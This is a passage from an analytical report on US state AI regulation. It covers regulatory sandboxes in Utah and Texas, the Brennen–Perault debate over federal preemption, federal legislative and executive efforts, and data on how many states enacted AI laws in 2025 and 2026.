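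Brennen and Perault accepted that PPTs would temporarily relax some consumer protections. They argued that testing anything new involves some risk, that supervised trials reduce that risk, and that consumers would benefit from better laws later. The model bills provide less protection than this argument suggests. Companies would have to warn users clearly that a product was experimental, but a sentence in the terms of service, which hardly anyone would see, would count as a clear warning.

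Another worry is regulatory capture, in which regulators who work closely with an industry come to favor it. Brennen and Perault thought that regulators would learn more about technology by talking to companies, and that public reports would keep the relationship honest. The audit committee helps their case because it would include legislators, state agencies, academics, industry and nonprofits. If each group gets at least two of the 11 seats, as the bill seems to intend, industry could hold no more than three. However, the commerce department, not the committee, would decide which companies to admit and when to end a trial.

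Trials might also attract too few companies. Nevada's business department reported in 2022 that American sandboxes had few participants, partly because potential applicants doubted that joining was worthwhile. Brennen and Perault replied that a PPT would offer companies legal relief, regular contact with regulators and a chance to influence policy. They cited a study of Britain's sandbox for financial companies, which found that participants raised about 15 percent more capital over the following two years, apparently because the regulator's oversight reassured investors. The study is decent evidence that contact with regulators is valuable in finance, but it may be less valuable to a chatbot company, whose investors worry less about licensing.

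Finally, a small trial may not show what would happen if everyone used a product or followed a rule. Brennen and Perault acknowledged this but thought incomplete evidence was better than none. A bigger problem may be that the companies volunteer. The bills don't require the random assignment that Perault and Woods recommended, or even a comparison group. If only careful companies applied, few people might be harmed, and the audit committee could wrongly credit the new rule.

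### The AI sandboxes in Utah and Texas

It is unclear whether any state has enacted a version of the four bills. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024) listed broad AI laws in only four states as of October 2025, but it excludes narrower laws and so would not include a law like the age assurance bill. Two of those states, Utah and Texas, have AI sandboxes that resemble the Center's proposals.

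Utah's governor signed the state's law in March 2024, according to DataGuidance, about six weeks after the model bills came out. Utah already had sandboxes for other industries, which Brennen and Perault had cited as examples. The similarities between the law and the model bills may therefore come from older sandbox laws, and the timing doesn't show that the bills influenced the law.

Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), a state AI office negotiates a separate agreement with each company. The agreement may limit how many people can use the product, and it may reduce fines or give the company time to fix a violation instead of waiving a law. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) added a second kind of agreement, which clarifies how an existing law applies to a product. This could help companies that are willing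 to follow the law but unsure what it requires.

Texas's program began in January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025), the attorney general and state agencies can't punish participants for violating laws the program has waived. The program can't waive certain core rules, including a ban on AI systems designed to encourage self-harm.

| | Center's generative AI bill | Utah | Texas |
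|---|---|---|---|
| First test period | 12 months | Up to 12 months | Up to 36 months |
| Extensions | Up to 12 months | Up to two, of 12 months each | For good cause, with no stated limit |
| Legal relief | No state enforcement of four kinds of law | Negotiated with each company | No state punishment under waived laws |
| Oversight | 11-member audit committee | Regular audits by the AI office | Quarterly company reports to a state agency |

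Neither state's law sets up a trial of a new liability rule like the one in the PPT. Utah comes closer to regulatory curiosity because its office must choose topics to study, evaluate possible regulations with companies, and recommend legislation. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) described the state as learning as it goes.

Utah's AI office has also found participants, signing agreements in October 2026 with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other companies, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the new pilots cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The pilots' outside evaluators are useful because the companies and the AI office will not be the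 only judges of the results.

Health care may be an unusually good fit for a sandbox, though. Brennen and Perault noted that sandboxes work best in heavily regulated industries, and a company that wants software to renew prescriptions faces many rules. A company testing an ordinary chatbot faces fewer, so it would gain less from joining. Texas, whose program is open to many industries, could provide a broader test. Little public information is available so far about who has joined, but the law requires the state to report the number of participants to the legislature every year.

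## Differing state rules and the fight over federal preemption

Brennen and Perault both still worked at UNC when Marketplace interviewed them for *Identifying the trade-offs in online age verification* (June 2023). Asked about the patchwork of state age verification laws, Brennen called it an opportunity to experiment and learn, and wanted the federal government to pay for a study comparing the states. Perault completely agreed, but warned that complying with many sets of rules is usually hardest for startups. A large platform can afford to build one version of its product for Louisiana and another for New York, but a small one may not be able to.

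Since 2025, Congress and the Trump administration have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. The two men now emphasize opposite halves of that conversation.

### Experiments and compliance costs

Brennen's argument assumes that nobody yet knows which rules work best, and in the case of AI that is hard to dispute. It also assumes that companies behave differently in different states, that somebody measures the results, and that lawmakers elsewhere use those results.

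Researchers could test whether companies behave differently under different state rules by comparing their products across states. If a company follows the strictest state's rule everywhere, no unaffected states remain for comparison. This is a bigger problem for AI than for age checks because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country.

The argument is probably weakest on measurement, since states rarely collect good data on what their laws achieve. Evidence that lawmakers copy each other is stronger. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which criminalizes sharing intimate images without consent, after dozens of states had debated or enacted similar laws. That shows that ideas move from states to Congress, but not that Congress learned which state's version worked best.

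Perault's argument depends on the assumptions that state laws impose different duties on the same company, that each extra set of rules costs small companies proportionally more than large ones, and that companies can't avoid the cost by staying out of a state. To justify preemption, he must also show that a uniform rule would be cheaper without giving up too much protection. Researchers could test the first assumption by comparing the text of the laws. To test the others, they would need data on compliance spending by company size and evidence on whether startups leave states that regulate them.

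The best figure offered as evidence that differing state rules hurt small companies comes from a law that sets largely the same rules across the European Union. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) cites a study of Europe's privacy law, after which small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. The study is evidence that regulation hurts small companies more, not that differing rules do, and a single federal AI law could have the same effect.

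### The federal effort since 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI regulations, both existing and new. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Late that year, supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Several Republicans in both chambers opposed this, according to Reason (2025), which expected a standalone bill to fall short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

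President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order does not itself invalidate any state law, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) points out.

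The order also called for a proposal to Congress. According to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, that proposal could not preempt state laws on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions did not limit which laws the task force could challenge, but the White House said separately that it would not target laws protecting consumers and children.

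The task force began work in January 2026, and on March 20 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Reports differ on how active the task force has been. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, found no indication that the administration had sued over a state AI law. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) mentions a Justice Department suit over Colorado's AI act and another by Elon Musk's company xAI. Colorado rewrote the act in May, before a court ruled on either suit.

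On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Prominent members of both parties attacked it. In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. It would require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information, undergo independent audits, and report serious incidents. It would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in those three areas. The requirements would vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This variation partly addresses Perault's concern about startups.

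Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. By early December, Congress had not preempted state AI laws. Democrats take over the House in January, and Trahan now wants "floor preemption," which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

A federal floor would leave many of the differences between state laws in place, because states could still exceed it in different ways. Someone would also have to decide what counts as more protective. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but weaker audits.

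### Perault's case at Andreessen Horowitz

Perault was head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz by February 2025, when Marketplace interviewed him for *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). He argued that people expect technology to work the same way everywhere, just as they expect a message sent from Baltimore to arrive normally in Durham. He wanted regulators to punish harmful uses of AI under consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust law, but not to regulate model development. He called rules on development "a tax on math." His employer invests in AI startups and would benefit from lighter rules, but he had already raised concerns about the burden on startups while at UNC.

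In their September 2, 2025 essay on the Commerce Clause, Perault and his colleague Jai Ramaswamy argued that some state AI laws may be unconstitutional even if Congress does nothing. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, a principle called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state law may violate it by discriminating against outsiders or by controlling conduct entirely outside the state. It may also fail the *Pike* balancing test, named after a 1970 case, if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

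The main obstacle to the argument is a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. The Court ruled this way partly because farmers could change all their farms, set aside some pigs for California, or stop selling there.

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI startups often lack these choices. Suppose a developer in Washington State releases a model that anyone can download, and a New York company builds a service on it. The developer could then be subject to New York's RAISE Act, even if it had never dealt with anyone in New York. The developer can't reliably keep the model out of one state, and it can't raise the price of a free product to cover its costs.

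This is a difference between software and pork, but it mostly concerns open models. A company that runs its model on its own servers has more control over who uses it. In the version of the RAISE Act that Perault and Ramaswamy discussed, the threshold also depended on the cost of training. They object that this counts spending outside New York, but such a threshold should exempt many of the startups they want to protect.

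The legal argument faces resistance too. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that judges might see giving a product away as a company's preferred way of doing business, which the pork decision doesn't protect. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026) describes Trump's order as at odds with how the doctrine has developed. In the argument's favor, a federal appeals court in 2025 struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it controlled sales outside the state.

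*The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, April 14, 2026) acknowledged that judges almost never have the data to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier essay's claim that many state AI laws impose costs that "far outweigh local benefits." If systematic data are missing, neither supporters nor opponents of these laws can be confident about whether the costs exceed the benefits.

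Ramaswamy and Perault propose remedies that resemble the Center's earlier work. Each state AI bill would come with estimates of its costs and benefits, and reviewers would check every six to twelve months whether the estimates were right. The two also recommend sandboxes, policy experiments and a yearly federal study of state AI laws, which is close to what Brennen suggested in 2023. Companies could report their compliance costs anonymously, though those that most dislike a law would have the strongest reason to report high costs.

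A complete ban on state AI laws would leave this study with little new to examine. Perault's published position is narrower. In the September essay, he and Ramaswamy rejected the view that states should stay out of AI entirely and said states should regulate harmful uses within their borders.

### Brennen and the case against preemption

Brennen and Zeve Sanderson opposed the moratorium in a May 2025 Washington Post op-ed, *A Dangerous Plan to ‘Win’ the AI Race is Circulating*. They conceded that some state proposals were misguided, that people's rights varied from state to state, and that companies would find uniform laws easier to follow. They didn't want to leave AI regulation to the states alone. Their main objection was that Congress would stop states from regulating AI without setting any federal rules instead.

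They also thought Congress could learn even from failed state laws. Age verification laws, for example, had unintentionally helped foreign pornography sites that ignored them, a problem Congress can now plan for.

Brennen also disagrees with Perault about what slows companies down. DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* quotes him as saying that regulatory uncertainty harms innovation more than complicated compliance does. Trump's order probably adds uncertainty, because a company can't tell which state laws will survive. States also create uncertainty, as Colorado did with its AI act.

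People in the debate have used the Center's work. The advocacy group Tech Oversight (2025) quoted the op-ed in a list of statements against the moratorium. In arguing for limits on state laws, Perault and Ramaswamy contrasted 238 state technology laws in 2024 with one federal law. That figure matches the Center's survey, though they don't name the Center.

Another opponent, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission can override state law. The commission had proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which federal rules would displace a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC's objection is strong against executive action, but it wouldn't apply to an act of Congress.

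CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* criticizes the administration for attacking state laws well before a durable federal framework exists. Brennen's objection is similar, and both weaken if Congress passes real protections. The FRONTIER Act is therefore harder to oppose on these grounds than the moratorium was, at least within the three areas it covers.

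### Are state laws converging?

Another reply to Perault is that the patchwork of state laws is smaller than it sounds. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute unconnected to Brennen, says the patchwork argument rests on "misleading and weak evidence." White House adviser David Sacks described fifty states going in fifty directions and cited 1,200 AI bills introduced in 2026, but most bills never become law.

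Hayden (2026) examined 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies. Only 33, in 12 states, specifically regulated those who develop or deploy AI. Many of the rest funded programs or dealt with deepfakes. Hayden still sees a place for carefully limited preemption and argues that the state laws show a consensus Congress could build on.

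The count is good evidence that not every AI bill is a burden. It is weaker evidence that state laws are converging, because laws on the same subject can still require different things. The twelve states also include California and New York, whose laws apply to most of the leading developers.

By July 2026, state legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots that year and enacted 14, according to Brennen. Most built on the 2025 laws in California and New York, which require companies to warn users that a chatbot isn't human and to address self-harm. But Republican-backed bills were more likely to have strong requirements for age verification and parental oversight. A company could therefore use the same warning almost everywhere but still need different sign-up procedures.

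The laws on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, are more alike. California and New York both require developers to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York allows 72 hours and California generally allows 15 days, so a developer that reports everything within 72 hours should usually meet both deadlines. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026 that also requires yearly outside audits. These differences raise costs, but they don't force a company to break one state's law to follow another's. Perault warned in February 2025 that California and Texas rules might conflict, but he gave no example.

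Text comparison could better test whether state AI laws are becoming more alike. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) compared 1,804 state and federal AI bills with model bills to identify copying. They found far fewer bills resembling a model bill from the software company Workday in 2025 than in 2024. Applying the method to enacted laws would show whether their wording is converging. A lawyer would still have to check the duties each law imposes, since a small change in a definition can alter whom it covers.

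### Did federal pressure slow the states?

Brennen's midyear count is early evidence of whether Trump's order discouraged states from legislating on AI. By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws, compared with 39 states and 121 laws by the same date in 2025. Brennen suggested that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws without dramatically reducing the number of laws.

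Some of the change occurred because the four legislatures that meet only in odd-numbered years had no regular session in 2026.

| By July 1 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 109 |
| Legislatures with a regular session that year | 50 | 46 |
| AI laws per legislature | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| States that enacted AI laws | 39 | 29 |
| Share of those legislatures | 78% | 63% |

After this adjustment, the number of laws barely falls, while the number of states passing them falls by less but still substantially. Of the 21 states without a new AI law, ten were still in session and four had held no regular session, so only seven legislatures had finished a session without passing one.

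Comparing 2026 with 2024 avoids most of the calendar problem, since both were election years with the same four legislatures out of session. By July 2026, states had already passed more AI laws than the 107 they passed in all of 2024. But 41 states passed at least one in 2024. Even if all ten remaining legislatures passed one, the number of states for 2026 would be only 39 unless a special session added another. This somewhat supports Brennen's suggestion, although states that had already passed a deepfake law, for example, may have had less left to do.

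If the threat to broadband money worked, states with more money at stake should have been less likely to pass AI laws. States that had enacted AI laws did have less broadband funding on average, at $742.2 million compared with $920.9 million for the others. Moving California into the first group would reverse the pattern. Brennen, who expected the state to pass AI laws, calculated that the averages would then be $873.7 million for states with AI laws and $779.6 million for states without them.

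Those last two figures appear to be swapped. California's allocation is about $1.86 billion. Including California, states with AI laws average $779.6 million and the rest average $873.7 million. The gap narrows from about $179 million to $94 million but doesn't reverse.

Even the corrected gap is weak evidence of a chilling effect. The four states with no regular session were allocated about $4.5 billion in total, most of it for Texas, and they couldn't have passed AI laws on the usual schedule. Without them, the average for states with no AI law falls to about $812 million, only $32 million above the average for states with one. Total funding is also a rough measure of the threat, because the order targeted only money not needed for building networks.

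Party control had no clear effect either. Brennen and colleagues predicted in the 2025 report that some Republican-led states might slow down on AI legislation. By July 2026, 61 percent of Republican trifecta states and 69 percent of Democratic ones had enacted AI laws. Excluding Texas, Montana and North Dakota, which had no regular session, raises the Republican share to about 70 percent. But California, Massachusetts and New Jersey were still considering major AI bills, so the Democratic share could rise later in the year.

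Federal pressure may have affected the topics of state laws more than their number. Brennen pointed to growing activity on child safety and data centers, which the order had listed as exceptions, but he thought both topics would have attracted attention anyway. States had begun retreating from broad algorithmic discrimination laws before the order.

But the 2025 report also said the push for a moratorium appeared to have "kick-started" several efforts in Democratic states, including the RAISE Act. "Kick-started" is probably too strong for the RAISE Act, because New York legislators introduced it in March 2025, two months before the moratorium appeared in the House. The moratorium could still have helped the bill pass.

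Both effects could be real, since the threat may make some governors cautious and give others a reason to sign. After the order, though, few states followed New York and California on frontier models. Illinois was the only state close to enacting a similar law by July 2026, while Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections. The Illinois bill passed with nearly unanimous support from both parties, and its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, telling the Associated Press that Illinois was "pretty independent."
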